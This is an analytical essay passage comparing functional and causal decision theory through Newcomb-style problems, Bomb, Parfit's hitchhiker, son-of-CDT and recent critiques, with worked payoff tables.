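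This is a good answer to MacAskill's complaint that FDT addresses a different question. Garfinkel had already stated a criterion of the kind Bensinger needed, that an act is rational only if the procedure with the highest expected lifetime value would have chosen it. He thought academics should care a lot about whether this is true. But the criterion competes directly with CDT, so its supporters have to show that acts are rational for this reason, not just that the procedure is a good one to have.

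### Son-of-CDT

Bensinger thought the distinction between criterion and procedure made things worse for CDT. A CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb-like problems will want to stop following CDT. If she could modify herself, she would adopt son-of-CDT instead.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The agent can rewrite her own program at time 1, and somebody copies her at time 2. She and the copy can each rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4.

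At time 1, a CDT agent sees that if she does nothing, she and the copy will both defect and get 1 each. If she rewrites herself to cooperate with the copy, the copy will inherit the change and they will each get 2, so she does it. If she misses this chance, then at time 3 she has the same preferences but can no longer affect the copy, which will cooperate with some probability p. Cooperating is worth 2p to her and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so she doesn't rewrite herself.

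Son-of-CDT's recommendations therefore depend on when an agent adopts it. An agent who adopts it at time t will from then on follow the policy that had the best expected causal consequences at t. She does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t, but no better than before in those that began earlier.

Garfinkel doubted that a CDT agent would change herself to cooperate with a twin, because this wouldn't make the twin cooperate. Bensinger said that was true of a twin who already exists, but not of one copied from her after she changes. The dollar payoffs from the earlier version of the dilemma bear this out. If the twin already exists, becoming a cooperator costs the agent $1,000 whatever the twin does. If she changes before the copying, she raises her winnings from $1,000 to $1,000,000.

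Bensinger considered the date arbitrary and illustrated this with voting. A woman who adopts son-of-CDT at 20 will coordinate with friends whose thinking converged with hers the summer after her birthday, but not the summer before. She will also ignore similarities that come from a shared childhood. In his simplified model, ten agents who follow the same procedure can each stay home and watch a film, for a small guaranteed benefit, or go to the polls, for a larger benefit if the other nine go too. He said that ten FDT agents will vote if they know that the others will vote under similar conditions.

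The voting model supports FDT less strongly than the twin case does. Suppose the film is worth 1 and a successful vote is worth 5. An agent who treats the others' choices as fixed, and thinks all nine will vote with probability q, votes if 5q is greater than 1, which means q is above 20%. A CDT agent who knew that the others would vote would therefore vote too. FDT only has an advantage when the agents would otherwise doubt that the others will vote.

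When a CDT agent considers a new procedure, she asks whether adopting it will cause other people to act differently, so the date isn't quite the right dividing line either. Adopting it might change what her friends do if she persuades them to think as she does. But if she and her friends think alike because they all read the same book, even after her birthday, her choice won't affect theirs, and Garfinkel is right that she has no causal reason to take the correlation into account. The boundary follows from the causal standard, so it is less arbitrary than Bensinger suggested.

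It can still be expensive, as Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail problem illustrates. An honest researcher who is good at predicting AI systems has the original source code of a wealthy AI. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. After he gets the code but before he decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

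A CDT agent declines the rewrite. The researcher's prediction depends on the original code, which the agent can no longer affect, so it concludes that the rewrite can't prevent the blackmail and would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. If it is certain that the blackmail is coming, it will even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Son-of-CDT gives the same answer, because the AI can't adopt it before its own original code exists. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a function that the researcher also computes. If the output is "refuse", he foresees this and doesn't release the virus, so the agent loses nothing.

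### Must a true theory recommend itself?

Garfinkel accepted that CDT is self-effacing, meaning that by its own standard agents should follow some procedure other than applying it directly. But philosophers usually treat this as a weak objection to a moral theory. Many think utilitarianism is self-effacing, because it is costly to calculate the effects of every act and others react badly to people who reason that way, but they don't conclude that it is false. He set out the argument against CDT roughly like this:

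1. Agents who apply CDT directly get less expected utility over their lives than agents who follow certain other procedures.
2. Agents should follow the procedure that will get them the most.
3. So they should not apply CDT directly.
4. If agents should not directly apply a criterion of rightness, that criterion is false.
5. So CDT is false.

Garfinkel thought step 4 could only rest on intuition. His own intuition favoured a conflicting principle, Don't Make Things Worse, according to which it is never rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse.

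Bensinger said he didn't need step 4. His main complaint was that people who follow CDT get less utility, whether or not they can modify themselves, and self-consistency was secondary. Someone who believes in CDT and so adopts son-of-CDT will do worse than an FDT agent. Someone who believes in CDT but follows FDT avoids this loss, but Bensinger couldn't see what her belief in CDT would then mean. Garfinkel agreed that believing in CDT while following FDT makes no sense for an agent choosing her own procedure, though it can make sense for someone building other agents. A believer in CDT who builds twin AIs should make them cooperate, but she should defect if she finds that she *is* one of two existing twins.

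Garfinkel also thought "less utility" was ambiguous. If we count the causal effects of adopting a procedure, son-of-CDT does best by definition. FDT does better if we count everything that depends on the output of the agent's decision function, but CDT theorists reject that measure, so using it to argue against CDT assumes the conclusion. Bensinger proposed comparing the average utility that agents actually get, because "expected utility" means different things in different theories. Garfinkel replied that even FDT theorists judge decisions by their expected value, and that someone who takes a bad gamble and gets lucky hasn't chosen more rationally than someone who takes a good one and loses.

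Averaging over enough agents deals with luck, but we still have to decide which agents to compare. These are the average winnings in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is 99% accurate:

| Players | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Those whose opaque box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Those whose opaque box is empty | $0 | $1,000 |

One-boxers are much richer as a group, but among players with the same amount in the opaque box, two-boxers are always $1,000 ahead. Bensinger and a CDT theorist can agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about what to choose, because they compare different players. Bensinger compares all one-boxers with all two-boxers, because the way an agent decides helps determine what the predictor puts in the box. A CDT theorist compares only players whose boxes have the same contents, because nothing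 the agent does now can change those contents.

Bensinger said the arguments he had seen for CDT were either circular or came down to CDT feeling right. Another participant asked whether the case for FDT was any better, since each side seemed to start from principles it liked. Bensinger answered that his argument would beg the question only if CDT's supporters didn't want utility, and they do. But they deny that comparing all one-boxers with all two-boxers shows an agent which act will get her more utility. Bensinger's argument isn't circular, but it needs a premise like Greene's about what to compare, and that premise rests on intuition as much as Garfinkel's principle does.

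They also disagreed about what "rational" means. Garfinkel said many philosophers use it for a normative property that nobody can define in other terms. He argued that it can't just mean "winning", because someone who buys a lottery ticket with a slightly favourable expected value and a one-in-a-billion chance of the prize will almost certainly lose. Bensinger thought decision theory was normative in the way that medical advice is for people who want to be healthy. He said that if CDT is better than FDT, something has to make it better. Garfinkel allowed that there may be no irreducible facts about rationality, but he thought that in that case the philosophers' question has no answer and no decision theory is correct.

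### Schwarz's referee report

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz explained his objections to the FDT paper, which he had refereed for a philosophy journal. He recommended resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. Schwarz finds some of FDT's recommendations "insane". If you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, he says, of course you should pay. But he adds that this was not why he declined to recommend publishing the paper as it stood, since he is rarely convinced by papers that journals do publish. He thought the paper didn't make clear what an agent is supposed to imagine when she weighs an act, and that its criticisms of CDT and EDT were superficial or mistaken. It also failed to mention Gauthier or Justin Fisher, whose theories closely resemble FDT. Bensinger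 largely concedes this last point when he remarks on the paper's poor grasp of the literature.

Schwarz grants that blackmailers are less likely to target FDT agents, and that this would matter to an engineer trying to build a successful agent. But he thinks the engineer could get similar benefits by building a CDT agent who cares about other people, or one too proud to give in to threats. Either agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem practically never arises in worlds like ours. He also says there is no neutral way to define the "fair" problems in which FDT is supposed to do best. A CDT theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the result depends on the contents of a box, which the agent can't control.

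His most difficult case for FDT is Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather be miserable than not exist. If following FDT meant not having children, his father would probably not have had him, so if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent with the same father doesn't have children and is better off.

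Greene's method can't settle this case until we decide whose theory to vary. If the experimenter varies only the son's, the CDT son does better. If she also varies the father's, the FDT son does better by his own standards, because a CDT father would not have had him. A defender of FDT needs a reason to prefer the second experiment, and the general idea that we should judge theories by their results doesn't provide one.

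### Commitment theory

In July 2026 the writer Elias Schmied proposed avoiding the dispute by calling LessWrong's theories "commitment theory" instead of treating them as decision theories. Suppose a near-perfect predictor will threaten to publish an embarrassing secret unless you pay him $100, but only if he expects you to pay. Everyone agrees that you should commit in advance to refusing, if you can. Schmied generalises this to a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who makes it will act much as an FDT agent does, but she doesn't have to believe that refusing is *rational* once she has been threatened.

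This preserves the distinction that MacAskill and Garfinkel wanted, and it resembles global CDT. Schmied thinks it covers more cases, including counterfactual mugging, where an agent who already knows that the coin landed tails gains nothing by having a disposition to pay. But if a CDT agent commits today, her causal reasons only cover predictions that depend on what she does from today onwards. She therefore ends up with son-of-CDT, and an AI in the same position would still pay in retro blackmail if the researcher already had its code. Schmied replies that humans can mostly ignore this problem, because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter. The problem is harder to dismiss for an AI whose original code somebody has kept.

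Bensinger could accept most of the recommendations, but not the concession that refusing is irrational. Schmied doesn't really accept it either. He has said that FDT's supporters are right that the locally irrational act is correct, but don't properly explain why. In his sequence *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he argues that the full view depends on metaphysical commitments, and that these are true.

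## How does he answer MacAskill's bomb case and the charge that FDT is vague?

The best-known objection to FDT is a case called Bomb, which MacAskill introduced in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will slowly burn to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to predict your choice. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right, and otherwise left it empty. She gets only one prediction in a trillion trillion wrong. She left you a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

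CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left, because if her function outputs Left, the simulation almost certainly did too, in which case there is no bomb. MacAskill says this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain of the result of each act should take the one with the highest payoff. He considers FDT's advice much more implausible than the worst advice CDT or EDT gives. He answers the objection that nobody is ever completely certain by saying that a principle about near-certainty would do just as well.

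Before the prediction, though, taking Left is the better policy. Suppose that burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing L dollars. If her policy is to take Left even when she sees the bomb, she loses L only when the predictor makes a mistake, so her expected loss is L ÷ 10^24. If her policy is to pay, she loses $100. Left is better as long as L is below $10^26. For someone who values her life at $10 billion, the expected loss from taking Left is a hundred-trillionth of a dollar. But the rare agent who sees the bomb burns to death when she could have paid $100 to live.

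FDT only gives this advice if the simulation sees a bomb too. In a comment on the critique, Wei Dai pointed out that a simulation that sees an empty Left box will obviously take it. The real agent then sees a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake, and being willing to pay when she sees one costs her nothing in other cases, so UDT also recommends Right. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, Schmied removes the ambiguity by having the predictor ask what you would do if you saw the bomb.

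### The policy and the act

Bensinger discussed Bomb in his 2019 exchange with Garfinkel, who had used it to show that FDT-like theories violate Don't Make Things Worse. He replied more generally that avoiding the bomb means giving up more utility across most possible cases to gain less in this one. That is true of the expected totals, though the agent saves only $100 in each ordinary case and loses her life in the exceptional one. He quoted Demski's comparison with a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one, loses, and complains that the bet no longer looks rational. He also quoted Demski's rule that anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it, and that we should then judge agents by how well they do across every situation this process can produce.

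The comparison with the gambler is incomplete, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, while the agent in Bomb can still save her life. Vaniver, a MIRI employee who also commented on the critique, gave an example that includes this later decision. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin, her $2 against your $1. Either side can back out after losing, and the predictor will pay only if she predicts that you would have paid had you lost. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, you should keep your dollar once you have lost. An agent who follows this principle never wins anything from the predictor, while one who pays when she loses makes 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 per bet on average.

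Other commenters mentioned Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him $1,000 when you get there. Once you are in town, paying gains you nothing, so under Guaranteed Payoffs you should keep the money. But a driver who can predict this leaves you in the desert. Many people who would avoid the bomb think you should pay the driver, so they can't consistently appeal to Guaranteed Payoffs against FDT.

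Bensinger also replied that CDT itself recommends abandoning Don't Make Things Worse, because son-of-CDT sometimes violates the principle too. He asked why a CDT agent who had lost the feature that made her theory attractive wouldn't simply switch to UDT.

Garfinkel answered that a commitment can be rational even if the act it later requires is not. In his version of Bomb, Omega puts $1,000,000 in a transparent box if he predicts that you will open it, and a bomb if he predicts that you won't. Omega is wrong about once in a trillion times. Garfinkel thought it would be deeply irrational to open the box after seeing the bomb, since you would be killing yourself despite badly wanting to live. But he thought it could be rational to take a pill beforehand that turned you into someone who would open it. The pill almost guarantees you the million, and is worth taking unless your death would be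 as bad as losing about $10^18. He had a strong intuition only about acts, and almost no intuition that it is irrational to commit yourself to an act that makes things worse.

Another participant doubted that the intuition was so precise. They thought "A rational person would not take a decision that definitely makes things worse" sounds about as plausible as Garfinkel's principle, and that people notice the difference only after thinking about Newcomb's problem. If so, the intuition only partly supports CDT, since under CDT, rational people should become agents who sometimes make things worse.

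Bensinger wanted to know where the principle's authority comes from, and was happy for Garfinkel to say he didn't know yet. If the principle expresses something people value for its own sake, Bensinger doubted that a "warm glow of feeling causally efficacious" could outweigh everything else they care about. If it is meant to help people get what they want, he thought it fails, because UDT does this better. Garfinkel could reject all three answers, since on his view rationality needn't consist in anything else. The disagreement about Bomb, like the one about success, therefore leads to the question of what "rational" means.

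### Agents who care only about themselves

Wei Dai accepted that one version of MacAskill's argument works against UDT as advice for humans. Suppose the simulation sees a bomb too, so an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is disposed to take Left, she is almost certainly the simulation, because the real agent sees a bomb only when the predictor makes a mistake.

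This doesn't persuade an agent who cares only about herself and not about her copies. If she is the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is the real person, taking Left will kill her. She therefore takes Right. UDT can't represent her preferences, because its utility functions rank complete histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". In effect, it requires an agent to be altruistic towards her copies.

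Dai thought people plausibly do have selfish values of this kind, but he saw no reason to give them to an AI. Someone replied that even a selfish agent would want to bind herself to Left before she opened her eyes. Dai agreed, but he didn't know how to show that an agent who hadn't bound herself would be irrational to take Right without showing that her values are wrong.

This complicates Bensinger's view that the same standards apply to brains and machines. It doesn't refute the view, because Dai's distinction depends on what an agent values, not on what she is made of. But decision theory is usually thought to tell agents how to pursue whatever they value, and on Dai's account UDT can't do this for a kind of selfishness that many people probably have.

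### Determinism and the empty box

Bensinger also suggested why CDT appeals to people, though he said he could easily be wrong. He thought CDT's supporters mostly suspect FDT of magical thinking, because it tells agents to choose as though they controlled something in the past. He replied that a superstition should eventually leave its believers worse off, whereas FDT keeps doing better than its rivals. In his view, CDT's supporters are the ones mistaken about the world, because they feel free to do anything at the last moment when their decisions are part of a larger deterministic process.

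Bensinger uses a transparent Newcomb problem in which the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. You decide in advance always to take one box, but when you see that the second box is empty, you change your mind and take the $1,000. He says this feels as if your brain is "escaping the iron chains of determinism", but that you have only discovered you were following a worse rule all along, since the predictor was also predicting your lapses of will. He compares choosing a rule for yourself to designing a factory robot that works well enough in 99% of cases to make up for the other 1%.

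Whether the rule really is worse depends on what the predictor asks, which Bensinger doesn't specify. She might fill the second box if she predicts that you will take only that box on seeing it full. Or she might also require you to take only that box on seeing it empty. With 99% accuracy, the average winnings are:

| Policy | She asks only about a full box | She asks about an empty box too |
|---|---:|---:|
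| Always take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take one box if it is full, both if it is empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Always take both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Taking both boxes when the second is empty then costs nothing, and an FDT agent does it too. Bensinger's example needs a stricter rule, in which the predictor also considers what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. Under that rule, changing one's mind and taking both boxes is part of a policy that costs $979,010 on average.

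Garfinkel wondered whether the argument was that an agent who was always going to take one box can't be someone who should have taken two. If so, he said, it works equally well against the claim that a CDT agent should have taken one, and perhaps against every claim about what anyone should do. Bensinger rejected that argument. He said that a decision is still a decision if something determines it, because deliberation is the process that settles which option the agent takes. He objected that, when the predictor is infallible, CDT agents choose by comparing outcomes that the problem rules out, such as taking both boxes and leaving with $1,001,000.

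Garfinkel replied that the problem also rules out taking one box when it is empty, which an agent following UDT would do. Another participant pointed out that FDT agents often aim at outcomes that their observations have already settled. The hitchhiker pays even after she has reached town, because her disposition to pay got her there.

Garfinkel had the stronger argument in this exchange. A CDT theorist can accept that her brain is deterministic and that the predictor foresaw everything she would do, and still think $1,000 is better than nothing once the box is empty. Determinism doesn't settle which facts she should hold fixed when she compares her options. Bensinger's diagnosis is a good reason to distrust the feeling of having got away with something, but Garfinkel's argument didn't rely on that feeling.

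### When are two processes the same?

FDT at least gives clear advice in Bomb, because the predictor ran a simulation of the agent. MacAskill argues that its advice is usually indeterminate, since no fact settles whether two physical processes are running the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. For 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336. The foreign calculator computes the same thing as ours if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, but something different if they use it as we do. MacAskill thinks the choice between these interpretations is arbitrary, and that it is just as arbitrary whether we say an agent and the predictor's simulation of her are running the same algorithm.

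Bensinger's remark that FDT is about outputs, not algorithms, answers part of this. He said an FDT agent can cooperate with anyone whose input-output behavior matches what FDT prescribes in the relevant dilemmas. Two programs that sort a list in different ways can therefore count as the same function. But the calculators display different things, and we have to interpret the displays before we can say whether their outputs match. One commenter suggested using the setup of the problem to interpret them. If a French simulation prints "deux boîtes" and the predictor responds by leaving the box empty, that output corresponds to "two boxes".

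It also isn't enough for the outputs to match. Your opponent in a prisoner's dilemma might follow a random list of moves that happens to agree with FDT in every dilemma you could face together. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, defecting would earn you an extra $1,000, because your opponent would still cooperate. To apply FDT, you need to know what the other process would have done if your function's output had been different, and a record of matching outputs doesn't show this. Bensinger's remark helps identify the function, but it doesn't supply the missing theory of logical counterfactuals.

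MacAskill's other example is a predictor who looks only at nationality. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, she can predict better than chance without simulating anyone. FDT would seem to treat this as mere correlation and recommend two-boxing. MacAskill says most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory.

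This is less damaging than it sounds. If the predictor fills the box for every Scot and for no English person, an English agent who takes one box gets nothing. Even an EDT agent takes both once she knows her nationality and how the predictor works, because her choice tells her nothing more about whether the box is full. Demski was willing to accept two-boxing in such cases. He also suggested that the link between choice and prediction might be partly logical. If 10% of Scots take two boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, supposing that one of them chooses differently might mean supposing that the others do too. But without a theory of logical counterfactuals, nobody can say how much the prediction would change.

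Demski conceded that the lack of such a theory would seem "damning" if some other approach could avoid the problem, but he doubted that any could. He argued that CDT also requires supposing that physical events went differently, and that physics is ultimately mathematics. A commenter replied that a physical model can determine exactly what follows from a sudden change to a system's state, even if the change itself breaks a physical law. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. He still had toy models in which the theory is precise, including one that defines an agent's possible actions by what it can prove about itself. Bomb is also simple to model as a one-player game, without any logical counterfactuals. These models show that the idea is coherent in some settings, but they don't show that it covers predictors who know an agent only roughly.

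### The June 2026 critique

The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog pressed both objections in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) and treated vagueness as the more serious one. A realistic predictor runs an algorithm similar to yours, not an exact copy. The blogger thinks there is no fact about what the predictor's algorithm would output in an impossible world where yours gave a different answer. If so, FDT gives no answer even in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

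The obvious solution, using probabilities to ask how likely the predictor is to have foreseen one-boxing given that you take one box, turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. Suppose a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and the predictor checks only for the gene. An agent who reasons this way takes one box, as though she could choose her genes. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't solve the problem, because an algorithm could check for the gene. Schwarz had already rejected the defence that CDT has the same trouble. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says a CDT theorist who imagines taking one box can imagine that her decision function outputs "one box", which involves nothing impossible.

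The essay also describes a case that is harder for Bensinger than Bomb. Everyone falls asleep, and a predictor who is 99.9% accurate wakes you only if he predicts that you will painfully cut off your own leg thirty years later. You wake up, and thirty years pass. Under FDT, you should cut off the leg unless losing it would destroy more than about 99.9% of the value of having woken. Bensinger could answer Bomb by saying that people who take Left almost never see a bomb, but in this case nearly everyone who follows FDT wakes up and loses a leg. He would have to defend cutting off the leg as necessary for being woken, just as paying the $1,000 is necessary for the hitchhiker to be rescued.

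*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (July 2026) gives the best reply, proposing a version of FDT without logical counterfactuals. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for processes that are isomorphic to her own decision process, meaning they match it once she relabels the inputs and outputs. If f is her function, g is the other one and φ is the relabelling, then φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x)). For each candidate, she finds the policy that would be best if her choice also determined what the other process does, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. She departs from CDT only if she expects to gain.

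Suppose Newcomb's predictor simulates the agent perfectly with probability p, and otherwise the opaque box is empty. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 to her, and taking both, as CDT recommends, is worth $1,000, so she takes one box if p is above 0.1%. The two calculators match once she reverses the signs. The gene does not match, because nothing she could choose would change it, so she takes both boxes. MacAskill had worried that a tiny difference in how a predictor works might change FDT's advice, but on this account the advice changes when the agent finds a match she can use.

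This gives FDT definite content in many cases, and it develops Bensinger's idea that the relation between inputs and outputs is what matters. The agent still has to judge, from ordinary evidence such as tests and knowledge of how the predictor works, whether a match is real and whether her choice determines what the other process does or merely correlates with it. People make similar judgements about causes, but they have far more practice at those than at judging whether something is a copy of them.

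The essay answers Bomb by turning it into a ransomware attack. An extortionist encrypts a company's data only if he predicts that it will pay, because attacking a company that refuses costs him money. A company with a policy of refusing is almost never attacked, but it suffers a large loss in the rare case that he predicts wrongly. Critics judge the refusal by that one case, while defenders judge it by the results of the whole policy, and the essay's author doesn't think the word "rational" settles who is right. Bensinger goes further, because he thinks CDT's supporters are mistaken about how decisions work.
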